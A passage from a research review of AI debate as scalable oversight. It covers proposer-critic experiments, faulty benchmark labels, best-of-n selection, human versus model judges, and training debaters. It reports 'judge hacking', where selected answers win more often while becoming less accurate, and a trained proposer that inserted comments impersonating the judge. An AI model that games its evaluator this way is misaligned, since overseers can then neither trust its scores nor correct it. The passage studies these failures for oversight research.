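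An experiment could isolate the effect of shared blind spots by showing the same debates to two judges, one from the critic's model family and one from another, that are equally accurate when they see only the answers. If the judge from the other family did better when the critic was wrong and equally well when the critic was right, that would suggest that the critic and the judge from its own family make the same errors.

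### When the answer key is wrong

A judge can also seem to fail because the benchmark has mislabelled the answer. In Elasky and Nakasako's two-proposer debates on BigCodeBench from February 2026, described earlier, debate made the closed judge GPT-5-nano accept far more of the programs that the tests marked wrong. It accepted 30% of them when it saw only the answers, 39% after double consultancy and 90% after a debate. Compared with the answer-only condition, debate changed 21% of all verdicts, and 76% of those changes made the verdict wrong according to the tests.

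Some of those programs may have been correct. In one task, three file names shorten to "txt", and the test requires three files with that name in one folder, which no file system allows. Both debaters wrote programs that gave the files different names. The judge rightly accepted both programs, but they failed the test, so the benchmark counted two false acceptances.

The February experiments already used a partly repaired version of the benchmark. Elasky and Nakasako had found broken tests in 171 of its 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208, and their repairs raised judge accuracy by 20 to 25 points. Elasky and colleagues reviewed every task again for a later version, BigCodeBench+ 1.0.0. They gave a language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, each task's instructions, tests and reference solution, along with a debate about the task, and had it look for faults. It flagged 552 cases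 of ambiguous instructions, 358 faulty tests and 243 tests that were too easy to pass. Some tasks had several faults.

In their review of the tasks, Elasky and colleagues changed 768, removed four and left 368 unchanged. They kept a new test only if the reference solution passed it. The review independently found nine of ten faults that users had reported publicly. The debates helped because disagreement between two models about a program often exposes an ambiguity in the task.

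Faulty tests may have hurt debate in particular because the debaters showed why their programs met the instructions, and the judge then accepted valid programs that the tests rejected. This is likelier than the paper's explanation, which is that a critic can exploit a broken test by truthfully pointing out that the program will fail it. The February debates with the 90% rate had no critic, and a critic's argument of that kind would lead a judge to reject programs, not accept them.

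It is unclear whether correct programs being marked wrong explains the whole effect. Debate raised the acceptance rate for programs marked wrong by 60 points over answer-only judging. If every additional acceptance was right, at least 60% of these programs must have been correct. That is a lot for a benchmark that had already been repaired once, although programs marked wrong would tend to come from the remaining faulty tasks. Repeating the same debates on the repaired tasks would settle the question, but Elasky and colleagues report no such test.

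### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Mathematics is different because a correct answer key may still be the wrong standard for judging an argument. In one pilot debate about sharing sweets among 25 students, Qwen3.5-122B added the numbers from 0 to 24 and answered 300. The critic agreed and called the derivation "logically sound", but the official answer is different. The critic had checked the arithmetic but not whether the proposer had understood the question.

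The pilot debate mentioned earlier was about the largest possible value of a ratio. The proposer claimed without proof that one particular sequence gives the maximum, and the critic accepted this decisive step without verifying it. The benchmark still gave the critic credit for agreeing because the final number was right.

Labelling solutions as correct based only on their final number can penalise a careful judge. Suppose 100 solutions reach the right number, but 15 of them do so through an invalid step. A judge that rejects only those 15 scores 85%, while one that accepts everything scores 100%. Training critics on such labels would reward them for ignoring bad reasoning whenever the final number is right.

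Elasky and colleagues suggest grading the solution against a rubric that covers its reasoning. Formal proofs avoid the problem in another way, because the Lean checker rejects any proof with an invalid step.

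## What happens when answers are selected to win

The labelling experiments left the proposer's answers unchanged and measured how well the judge assessed them. In a 2026 study, Arcadia Alignment used the judge's scores to decide which answers to keep, then measured the proposer's accuracy. Selecting answers this way is closer to how developers would use debate in training.

The group used best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The models stay the same, but the kept answers win more debates as n grows, much as a trained proposer's answers would. A training run would be a more direct test, but it is expensive, and its outcome depends on technical settings as well as on the rules of the debate.

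### The game tree

The 50 answers to each question, the 50 critiques of each answer and the 20 rebuttals of each critique form a tree. Once the judge has scored every debate in the tree, researchers can calculate the effect of stronger or weaker selection without generating more text.

To do this, they rank the N answers to a question from the lowest score (r = 1) to the highest (r = N). If they draw n answers at random, allowing repeats, the answer of rank r is the best one drawn with probability

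(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

Here (r/N)^n is the chance that no draw ranks above r. The formula then subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below r, because in that case the answer of rank r was never drawn.

With 50 answers and n = 1, every answer has a 2% chance of selection. With n = 10, the top answer has an 18% chance, the top five together have 65%, and the bottom 25 together have about 0.1%. Proposer accuracy is the sum of these probabilities over the correct answers.

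The same formula selects critiques, with the ranking reversed to favour those that leave the answer with the lowest score. Under a best-of-m critic, an answer's score is a weighted average over its 50 critiques, and a larger m gives more weight to those that lower the score most. The formula then uses these averages to select among the proposer's answers. In the longest game, it also favours the rebuttals that raise the score most. This approximates the max-min payoff described earlier.

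When m = 1, all 50 critiques count equally. The group calls this an unoptimised critic, but each answer's score still reflects the average of 50 critiques, so it is much less noisy than a score based on one.

### An example with two answers

Suppose a proposer has one correct and one wrong answer to a question, and a critic has written two critiques of each. The judge's scores below are invented for illustration.

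| What the judge has read | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Answer and critique A | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Answer and critique B | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With two equally likely answers and best-of-2 selection, the lower-ranked answer is kept only if both draws produce it, which has probability (1/2)² = 25%. The higher-ranked answer is kept the other 75% of the time.

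A best-of-2 critic uses the harsher critique 75% of the time and the milder one 25%. The correct answer then scores 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.51, and the wrong answer scores 0.75 × 0.00 + 0.25 × 0.59 ≈ 0.15.

| Critic | Correct answer's score | Wrong answer's score | Chance of keeping the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Average of both critiques | 0.53 | 0.30 | 75% |
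| Best-of-2 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 75% |

Without a critic, best-of-2 raises the average score of the kept answer from 0.70 to 0.75 but lowers its accuracy from 50%, the rate expected from picking at random, to 25%. This is judge hacking, in which the proposer's win rate rises while its answers become less accurate.

The critiques fix the problem by reversing the ranking of the two answers. A harsher critic widens the gap between their scores, but proposer accuracy stays at 75% because selection uses only the ranking and the correct answer was already ahead.

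### Questions, debaters and judges

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions, ten from LiveCodeBench and the rest from ARC-AGI-1 and miniF2F in Lean. The group first had Sonnet 4.6 try each candidate question eight times and kept those with a success rate above 5% and no higher than 60%, which meant one to four correct attempts. Selecting among answers can only improve results on questions that the proposer sometimes solves and sometimes gets wrong.

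The debaters were Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2. The judges were the open-weight models Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma4-12B. The main results pair Sonnet 4.6 with Qwen3.6-35B. The group published most results as charts, with few exact values in the text, but it puts the overall gain in accuracy from best-of-10 selection at 20–40%.

### Selection without a critic

On LiveCodeBench, selecting answers by the judge's score alone led to judge hacking. As n rose from 1 to 20, the selected programs scored higher with the judge but passed the hidden tests less often. The group also reports judge hacking on Lean. But on ARC-AGI-1, similar selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

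Accuracy fell, so wrong programs must have been more common among the top-scoring answers than in the whole pool. Random errors in the judge's scores could not have caused this, because selecting on pure noise would keep correct and wrong programs in their original proportions. Something about the wrong programs must have led the judge to score them higher.

The group does not explain why the grid puzzles turned out differently. One possible reason is that the judge reads the proposer's reasoning on these puzzles, but sees only the finished program or proof on the other two benchmarks. Checking a stated rule against the training examples may be easier than running a program by hand.

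Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar problem on LiveCodeBench with smaller open-weight models. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems and then judged them itself. Zhou measured the gap between the share of kept programs that the judge accepted and the share that passed the tests. The gap grew from 20 percentage points with one program per problem to 58.8 points with best-of-16 selection, while the share that passed barely changed, from 27% to 29%. With a larger judge from the same family, Qwen3-8B, the gap was still 37.8 points.

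Zhou's result is milder than the Arcadia study's result on LiveCodeBench, because accuracy stayed flat instead of falling. It is still bad for a developer, because the judge accepted about 88% of the kept programs when fewer than a third worked. Zhou used no critic, and the smallest judge was the same model as the proposer, so it was no weaker.

Zhou also points out that this gap can never exceed 1 minus the proposer's accuracy, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of the answers. The judge can overstate the proposer's accuracy by at most 5 points when the proposer is right 95% of the time, but by up to 70 points when it is right 30% of the time. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 often gets wrong, which left room for a lot of judge hacking.

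### Adding a critique and a rebuttal

On LiveCodeBench and Lean, adding a critique lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy. Selecting answers to win had favoured wrong answers, but with a critique it favoured correct ones more often. The same general pattern held with several combinations of debater and judge.

Letting the proposer rebut the critique raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On Lean, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and led to a larger increase in the proposer's win rate, bringing back the problem that the critique had reduced.

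| Benchmark | Selection with no critic | Adding a rebuttal to the critique |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Accuracy falls as the win rate rises | Accuracy rises |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Accuracy rises |
| miniF2F in Lean | Judge hacking | Accuracy falls |

The instructions for the Lean debates suggest a possible cause. When the critic says that a lemma does not exist, the proposer, which is not allowed to concede, should reply with the lemma's name and exact form. A judge that cannot run Lean or look up the library has few ways to tell an accurate reply from an invented one. On a programming problem, it can at least trace the program on a small input. The group does not test this explanation.

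The gains on code and puzzles are compatible with the finding by Elasky and colleagues that removing rebuttals hardly changes the judge's labels, because the two studies measured different things. A rebuttal can change which answer ranks first without changing any labels. If it raises a correct program's score from 0.30 to 0.45 while a wrong program stays at 0.35, the judge still rejects both at a threshold of 0.50, but the correct program now ranks first, so selection favours it. Forced critics also attack every correct answer, so an honest rebuttal has more damage to repair than it would after a free critic.

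### Would more thinking do as well?

Debate adds a lot of text, so the gains might come from the extra computation. Arcadia Alignment tested this with the control mentioned earlier, in which the proposer works alone and can think for as long as the longest debate.

The extra thinking made the proposer more accurate on all three benchmarks, but debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. The extra thinking beat debate on Lean, and the group suggests that these proofs depend mainly on how long the proposer can reason without interruption. A developer with a fixed budget for Lean proofs would therefore do better to use it for the proposer's reasoning.

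The control matches the length of a single transcript, much less text than the debates produced in total. In the longest game, each answer's score is based on 50 critiques and 1,000 rebuttals. The experiment shows that debate beats a moderate increase in thinking on two benchmarks, but it does not compare the two methods at equal total compute.

The group also checked whether the one-word verdict was responsible for the results. When the open-weight judge Qwen3.6-35B reasoned in writing before giving its verdict on LiveCodeBench, proposer accuracy rose in the game without a critic, but little else changed. The group concludes that speeches from the stronger Sonnet 4.6 give the judge more useful information than its own further reasoning does.

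Zhou's results suggest that how the judge reasons matters. When the open-weight judge Qwen3-8B had to write its own solution before assessing the candidate program, its gap under best-of-16 selection fell from 37.8 to 22.7 points. The same rule widened Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 58.8 to 63.7 points because most of its own solutions were wrong. Writing a solution first can protect a judge that is able to solve the problem, even without a critic, but debate is meant for problems the judge cannot solve.

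Choosing hard questions could also have distorted the results, so the group repeated the comparison on 30 questions picked at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 solved in some but not all of 50 attempts. The general trends were the same, and rebuttals helped more on ARC-AGI-1 than in the original set.

The group used one set of debater instructions for each benchmark and did not measure how much the results of these checks depend on the wording. Prompts had a large effect in the labelling experiments. The group says that 28 questions are too few for broad conclusions.

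### Does a harsher critic help?

The original case for debate is that a proposer should face the strongest possible opposition. To test this, Arcadia Alignment varied the selection of critiques separately from the selection of answers, comparing a proposer selected against the average critique with one selected against a best-of-10 critic. Across the benchmarks, the best-of-10 critic made almost no difference to proposer accuracy. Selecting the most effective rebuttals also added little.

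On LiveCodeBench without rebuttals, the effect of selecting harsher critiques was noisy or negative. With rebuttals, it looked mildly positive when selection of the proposer's answers was strong. The group computed 95% confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resampled the questions, then the answers to each question and then the critiques of each answer. The intervals were too wide to show whether the benefit was real.

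The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. When the proposer's selection is weak, even a perfect critic can improve accuracy only a little, because both answers in a best-of-2 draw are often wrong. Making the critic slightly harsher also rarely changes how the answers rank. Making it much harsher can change the ranking more, but each answer's score then depends on fewer critiques. With a best-of-10 critic, the five harshest of the 50 critiques receive 65% of the weight, so chance affects the score more.

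Accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 was also close to its maximum once the debates included a rebuttal. The group suggests trying harder questions, or selecting the proposer's answers much more strongly until they start to exploit the ordinary critic. A harsher critic might be more useful then. The group does not yet claim to know whether selecting harsher critiques is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

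A follow-up analysis in the comments on the post helps explain the result. Extra critiques can improve selection by averaging out chance differences between critiques or by supplying a harsher one to choose. The analysis found that averaging had a large effect, but choosing the harshest critique had little effect except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

The example with two answers shows why averaging can matter so much. If the judge sees only one randomly chosen critique of each answer, half the time the wrong answer gets the mild critique, scores 0.59 and comes first. Best-of-2 therefore keeps the correct answer 50% of the time, no better than picking at random. Averaging both critiques raises this to 75% without making any critique stronger.

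Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the effect of such noise. Suppose a score equals an answer's true quality plus independent random noise, and quality follows a normal distribution. If the noise does too, the share of any gain in score that reflects a real gain in quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. Averaging 50 independent critiques would divide the noise variance by 50 and raise the real share to 1/1.02, or about 98%. The formula is only a rough guide because an answer is either right or wrong, and because 50 critiques from one model are likely to share errors, which averaging does not remove.

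According to the same comment, debate-like aggregation beat simple majority voting by about 20 percentage points, which the commenter found surprising. The finding weakens the case for a strong adversary in these experiments, because much of the benefit came from collecting many ordinary objections. A developer who collects only one critique per answer should therefore not expect the full gain shown in the main results.

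### Two LiveCodeBench programs

Results differed greatly between questions, which the average doesn't show. Arcadia Alignment reports that a harsher critic raised proposer accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions. It attributes this to stronger critics being better, on these questions, at giving an input on which the program fails and working out the correct output. The group published critiques of two incorrect programs, one from a question where the harsher critic helped and one from a question where it did harm.

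The helpful case is arc185_d, the random-walk problem described earlier, in which the tree has N arms of length M. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) and checked it only against the problem's sample, where N = 2, M = 2 and the answer is 20.

The group describes the harsh critique as a successful counterexample, although it miscalculated the correct value as 4. That critique brought the score down to 0.0. The milder critique left the score at 0.59. It ends with the example of a tree with three arms of length 2, for which the program prints 48, and the claim that the true value is almost certainly different.

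The milder critique is right that this tree is a failing input, though it could not supply the correct output. From the centre, the walker needs M² = 4 moves on average to reach the end of an arm, and another 4 to return. Each end is equally likely, so reaching all three takes 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 5.5 outward trips on average, with 4.5 return trips in between. The correct value is therefore (5.5 + 4.5) × 4 = 40. The open-weight judge was more convinced by the critique that stated a definite but wrong number.

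Choosing the harsher critique helped in this case because the program was wrong. A rebuttal could hurt on this problem, because the proposer could truthfully show that the critic's 4 is wrong and so lead the judge to trust an incorrect program.

The harmful case, labelled abc374_e, is the program described earlier whose search works only if costs fall steadily and then rise. In this problem, a factory has several production stages, each of which can use two types of machine with different capacities and prices. The program must find the largest output the factory can achieve within a budget. To find the cheapest mix of machines for a stage, it compares the costs of two options and discards part of the range.

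The critic raised the possibility of the weakness in the search, but both of its numerical examples contained mistakes. In one, a stage must handle 6 units, using machines that handle 2 units for a price of 3 or 3 units for a price of 4. The critic gave the costs with zero, one and two of the larger machines as 9, 7 and 8, but they are 9, 10 and 8. The correct costs rise before they fall, which would have supported the critic's point. The program still gets this case right because it checks all the options when there are only three.

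A target of 9 units with the same machines would have exposed the error. The costs with zero, one, two and three large machines are 15, 13, 14 and 12. The program compares the middle two, discards the last option and picks 13. So for a factory with only this stage and a budget of 12, it prints 8, although three large machines can handle 9 units.

This failing input is small and very close to the critic's own example, so the critic may have missed it partly because it had to write without reasoning first.

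When no critique contains a valid failing input, choosing the harshest one can reward false objections. In another invented example, one critique leaves a correct program with a score of 0.70, and a second, which contains a false trace, leaves it with 0.05. Two vague critiques leave a wrong program with 0.40 and 0.30. The correct program has the higher average score, 0.375 against 0.35, so best-of-2 keeps it 75% of the time. With a best-of-2 critic, the correct program's average falls to 0.21 and the wrong program's to 0.33, and the chance of keeping the correct program drops to 25%.

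### How far selection predicts training

In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, best-of-10 selection raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points and was strong enough to cause judge hacking. One small training step can use just as many samples, so best-of-10 may seem like too little optimisation to represent training. The group replies that a single step changes a model's behaviour only slightly, while best-of-n picks directly from the model's outputs. It regards success under best-of-n as necessary but not sufficient for a debate protocol to work in training.

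Gao and colleagues made the main earlier comparison between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They used a large reward model, a model trained to score answers, as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then used each method to optimise a language model against the smaller models. With both methods, the large model's scores for the answers first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's scores kept rising.

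They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. For best-of-n, it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. This gives about 1.4 for best-of-10, 2.0 for best-of-20 and 10 for best-of-60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tested. With d = √KL, the large model's score under best-of-n followed the curve d × (α − βd), where α and β depend on the imitation model. The score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls.

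Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to produce a similar effect. But when Gao and colleagues plotted the large model's score against the imitation's score, the curves for the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak. Arcadia Alignment therefore expects the direction in which accuracy changes with win rate to carry over to training better than the exact accuracy values. Gao and colleagues tested neither critics nor rebuttals, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the comparison is less clear with two players.

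Best-of-20 covers only the early part of such a curve. With a critic, some of the group's accuracy curves were already starting to bend down as selection of the proposer's answers increased. This may be judge hacking beginning again, so a critique that helps at best-of-10 may not keep helping through a long training run.

Best-of-n also selects answers separately for each question, whereas a trained proposer can learn a trick that works on many questions and use it everywhere. For instance, when Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. A pool of 50 answers from an untrained model may contain no examples of this.

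Both methods do show that a proposer can exploit a judge when there is no critic. Zhou observed this in training as well as in selection. After a Qwen3-4B model trained on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

The evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that a prompted critic was enough on most questions, but in preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than no critic, while a critic trained alongside the proposer helped. The studies used different tasks, and Kenton and colleagues used a closed judge, so best-of-n may not explain the disagreement. If it does, a critic that fails under best-of-n could still succeed with training, because it could learn objections too rare to appear among 50 samples. Arcadia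 Alignment plans to compare its method with full training runs.

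## Debates with assigned sides, human judges and trained debaters

In the experiments described so far, prompted models argued about a single proposed answer and another model judged the debate. Other researchers have assigned the debaters' sides, used human judges, or trained the debaters to win. Their results bear on how widely the proposer-critic findings apply, but most of these studies differ from those experiments in several ways at once.

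### Two answers, one of them right

The 2024 Google DeepMind study *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested debate on 128 questions from each of nine sets. In the assigned-side debates, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for three rounds before the judge chose between a right and a wrong answer. Only one of the four judges, Gemma 7B, was open-weight.

In six of the sets, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. One of the six included images, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge it. On that set, debate made no clear difference compared with answering alone (p = 0.11). Of the five text-only sets, one covered mathematics and coding, another tested logical deduction, and the rest tested science and general knowledge. The table gives the study's pooled results for these five.

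| Judge | Weights | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Open | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Closed | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | Lower |

If debate made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-3.5's would still appear about 4% of the time, so one such result among four judges is weak evidence. According to the study, the two losses occurred because Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and so had no stronger adviser to learn from. Gemma 7B is much weaker than the open-weight judges of 2026, so its result is a poor guide to how they would perform.

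In debates with assigned sides, refuting one of the two answers showed that the other was correct. This is the biggest difference from proposer-critic debate, where refuting a critic's objection doesn't prove that a program works.

The study also found that every debater won more often when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, which supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, this advantage didn't clearly grow as the debaters became more skilled. The debaters' earlier training may also partly explain the advantage, because it had rewarded honesty and may have made them bad at defending falsehoods.

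Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect on the judges' accuracy. Selecting the most persuasive of four drafts of each speech also had no significant effect on accuracy, although it made the debaters more likely to win. The study calls this a mildly negative sign for training. But the sides were fixed, so selection could change only how a debater argued, whereas in Arcadia Alignment's experiments it could also change the answer.

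In open debate, one debater defends the answer the model would give if asked directly. The researchers studied this by identifying which debater in each existing debate had defended that answer. Judges caught the model's wrong answers much more often after a debate than after consultancy, but did slightly worse when the model was right. Where nothing was hidden from the judge, overall accuracy was about the same for both.

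Debate and consultancy can produce equal judge accuracy but still affect training differently. In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After consultancy, the judge accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. After debate, it accepts 70 right answers and 11 wrong ones. The judge is correct 79 times in both cases, but training on its decisions after debate would reward six fewer wrong answers and six fewer right ones.

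### When the judge cannot see the text

Debate has helped judges more reliably when the debaters could read something the judge could not. The best-known example is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), which used questions about long stories from the QuALITY reading test. The debaters had the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the text. Debate improved the accuracy of both human and model judges, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

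*Empirical Progress on Debate*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar setup with stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. A judge who hasn't read the story can do little better than guess between the two answers, so the baseline is about 50%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. A verified quotation gives the judge a fact that neither debater could have invented.

Suppose a judge cannot read everything, and the honest debater can find a decisive quotation for 60% of the questions. If the judge guesses on the rest, accuracy rises from 50% to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 80%. Suppose a second judge can read everything and is already right 80% of the time. If debate corrects 30% of this judge's errors but reverses 5% of the correct verdicts, accuracy becomes 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 82%. Debate helps the first judge by supplying missing evidence, but it can help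 the second only by improving how that judge reasons about evidence already available.

The 2024 Google DeepMind study supports this explanation. On its three sets of questions about an article hidden from the judge, every judge except the open-weight Gemma 7B did better with a debate than with neither the debate nor the article. But all the judges did best when they could read the article, so the debates passed on only part of its contents.

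In programming and grid-puzzle debates, the judge can see everything it needs, so the large gains on hidden stories don't predict gains there. Hidden-text experiments may be more relevant to a supervisor who lacks time to read a long document or a large codebase, but that supervisor would still need some equivalent of the verified quotations.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, accepted at NeurIPS 2026) had people and AI models judge the same debates. The debates covered 100 pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technological subjects such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three speeches of up to 100 words per side.

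In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then gave up because such flights were not viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other debater argued that nobody can ban something that does not yet work. A reader who remembers Concorde can tell which statement is true, but the debate contains no verified quotations to help other readers.

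The study had 507 participants in five experiments. They chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again. The main result comes from 92 people, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In two other experiments, people also chose again right after reading a debate, before discussing it with anyone. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

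| What people did before answering again | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Read a debate (main experiment) | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Read a debate (people later discussed it together) | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Read a debate (people later discussed it with two models) | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

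Overall, the 324 people in the three debate groups went from 48.5% to 58.6% accuracy. This gain of about 10 points is smaller than the 16 points in the main result, but it comes from more than three times as many people. Debate corrected 58 people and misled 25, a difference that would be very unlikely if debate had no effect.

The advantage over consultancy is less certain. Participants in the main debate experiment finished nine points ahead of those who questioned a consultant, but the groups were so small that the margin of error is about 15 points. The debate group had also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Consultancy more clearly raised participants' confidence, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but did not improve their accuracy.

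Debate helped most when people began with a false belief about the subject as a whole, for example that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

Carro and colleagues also grouped the individual answers into threes and took the majority vote in each group, which was right 62.5% of the time after a debate. Discussion among the participants did not improve their accuracy but made them more confident.

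### Models judging the same debates

Eight models judged the same debates. The table gives their accuracy when the researchers did not instruct them to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Weights | Before the debate | After the debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Open | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |
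| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 |

All three open-weight judges became less accurate, but the only statistically significant changes were Gemma-3-4B's loss and GPT-5.2's gain. The order of the speeches explains much of the open-weight judges' decline. The researchers showed each debate twice, once with the true side first and once with the false side first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

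This bias could matter in proposer-critic debates, where the proposer always speaks first, because a judge that favours the first speaker would accept too many answers. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, a judge of similar size, accepted more programs after a debate. They kept the order fixed, so their results don't show whether the bias or the arguments caused the increase. Larger open-weight judges may be less prone to this bias.

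Most of the models already knew the facts, so in further runs the researchers instructed half the judges to hold a true belief about the subject and half to hold a false one. This lowered the closed models' initial accuracy to 50–54%, close to that of the human judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the other closed models hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain is about as large as the 10-point gain across all the people who read debates. The paper's title, which states that weaker models do not correct their judgements, is therefore too broad.

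The open-weight models did not improve significantly under any of these instructions. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 63.1% to 43.8%. Its judges that were assigned a false belief mostly changed their initially correct answers.

### Can a small model stand in for a person?

Small models would be useful substitutes for human judges if debate affected them roughly as it affects people. In this study, people improved after reading the debates, but the three small open-weight models got worse. An experimenter who had tested only those models would have concluded that the debates were misleading.

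The comparison does not show that people are better judges overall. The people began at about 48% accuracy and the uninstructed models at 68% to 93%. Gemini 3 Flash began at 93%, so it could gain at most seven points, and after its small gain it was still far more accurate than the people. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate but still finished 20 points ahead of them.

Giving the models false beliefs makes their initial accuracy look similar, but a model instructed to hold a false belief about supersonic aircraft probably still has the correct information, unlike a person who holds that belief. The model is also instructed both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gives strong reasons. Its second answer may reflect how it balances those instructions rather than how well it follows an argument.

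Earlier work also found different results for models in human roles. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views, and models with assigned personal profiles, as judges of disputed claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues report that the models with profiles were more accurate than both the people and the models without profiles. The two studies used similar methods to give models beliefs, so their results may depend on the subject or the details of the prompt.

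A better test of whether small models can substitute for human judges would use tasks like those in the proposer-critic experiments, with questions that people and small models get wrong equally often without special instructions. Carro and colleagues asked non-experts to choose between factual claims, so their results cannot show whether a person would benefit from a critique of a program. Following a program step by step is slow for people and fairly easy for many models, which could reverse the difference between human and model judges.

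### Training debaters on fixed sides

All these studies used existing models as judges and debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first evidence that training models to win debates makes the judge more accurate. A 2023 attempt had found no significant increase in accuracy.

The 2024 experiment used the QuALITY stories, and each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The experimenters trained the debaters with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred output in each pair more likely. Because the experimenters assigned the sides, a debater could learn to argue better but not to choose better answers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that better debaters inform the judge, but provides no evidence on whether debate improves a proposer's answers.

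### Training a proposer and a critic together

Kenton and colleagues tested this directly in August 2026. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model that did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The proposer solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more.

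The proposer's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that favoured it, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers compared this with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training that based the reward on the known answers.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
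| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised peak accuracy by only about two points, from 72.6% to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on known answers (77.3%). The results after the peak matter more to a developer without known answers. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell as training continued, while the reward kept rising.

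Without a critic, the comments impersonating the judge appeared in about 90% of the proposer's solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not start writing these comments, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

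Slower training may explain part of the delay in judge hacking. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower learning would delay judge hacking even if the critique had no effect, but it would not by itself explain the higher peak.

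#### What the critic learned

The researchers tried two sets of instructions for the critic. In one, they told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, much like the free critic of Elasky and colleagues. In the other, they told it to present the strongest case against every solution, much like Arcadia Alignment's forced critic. Training produced the same behaviour with both. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it was rewarded only for rejections.

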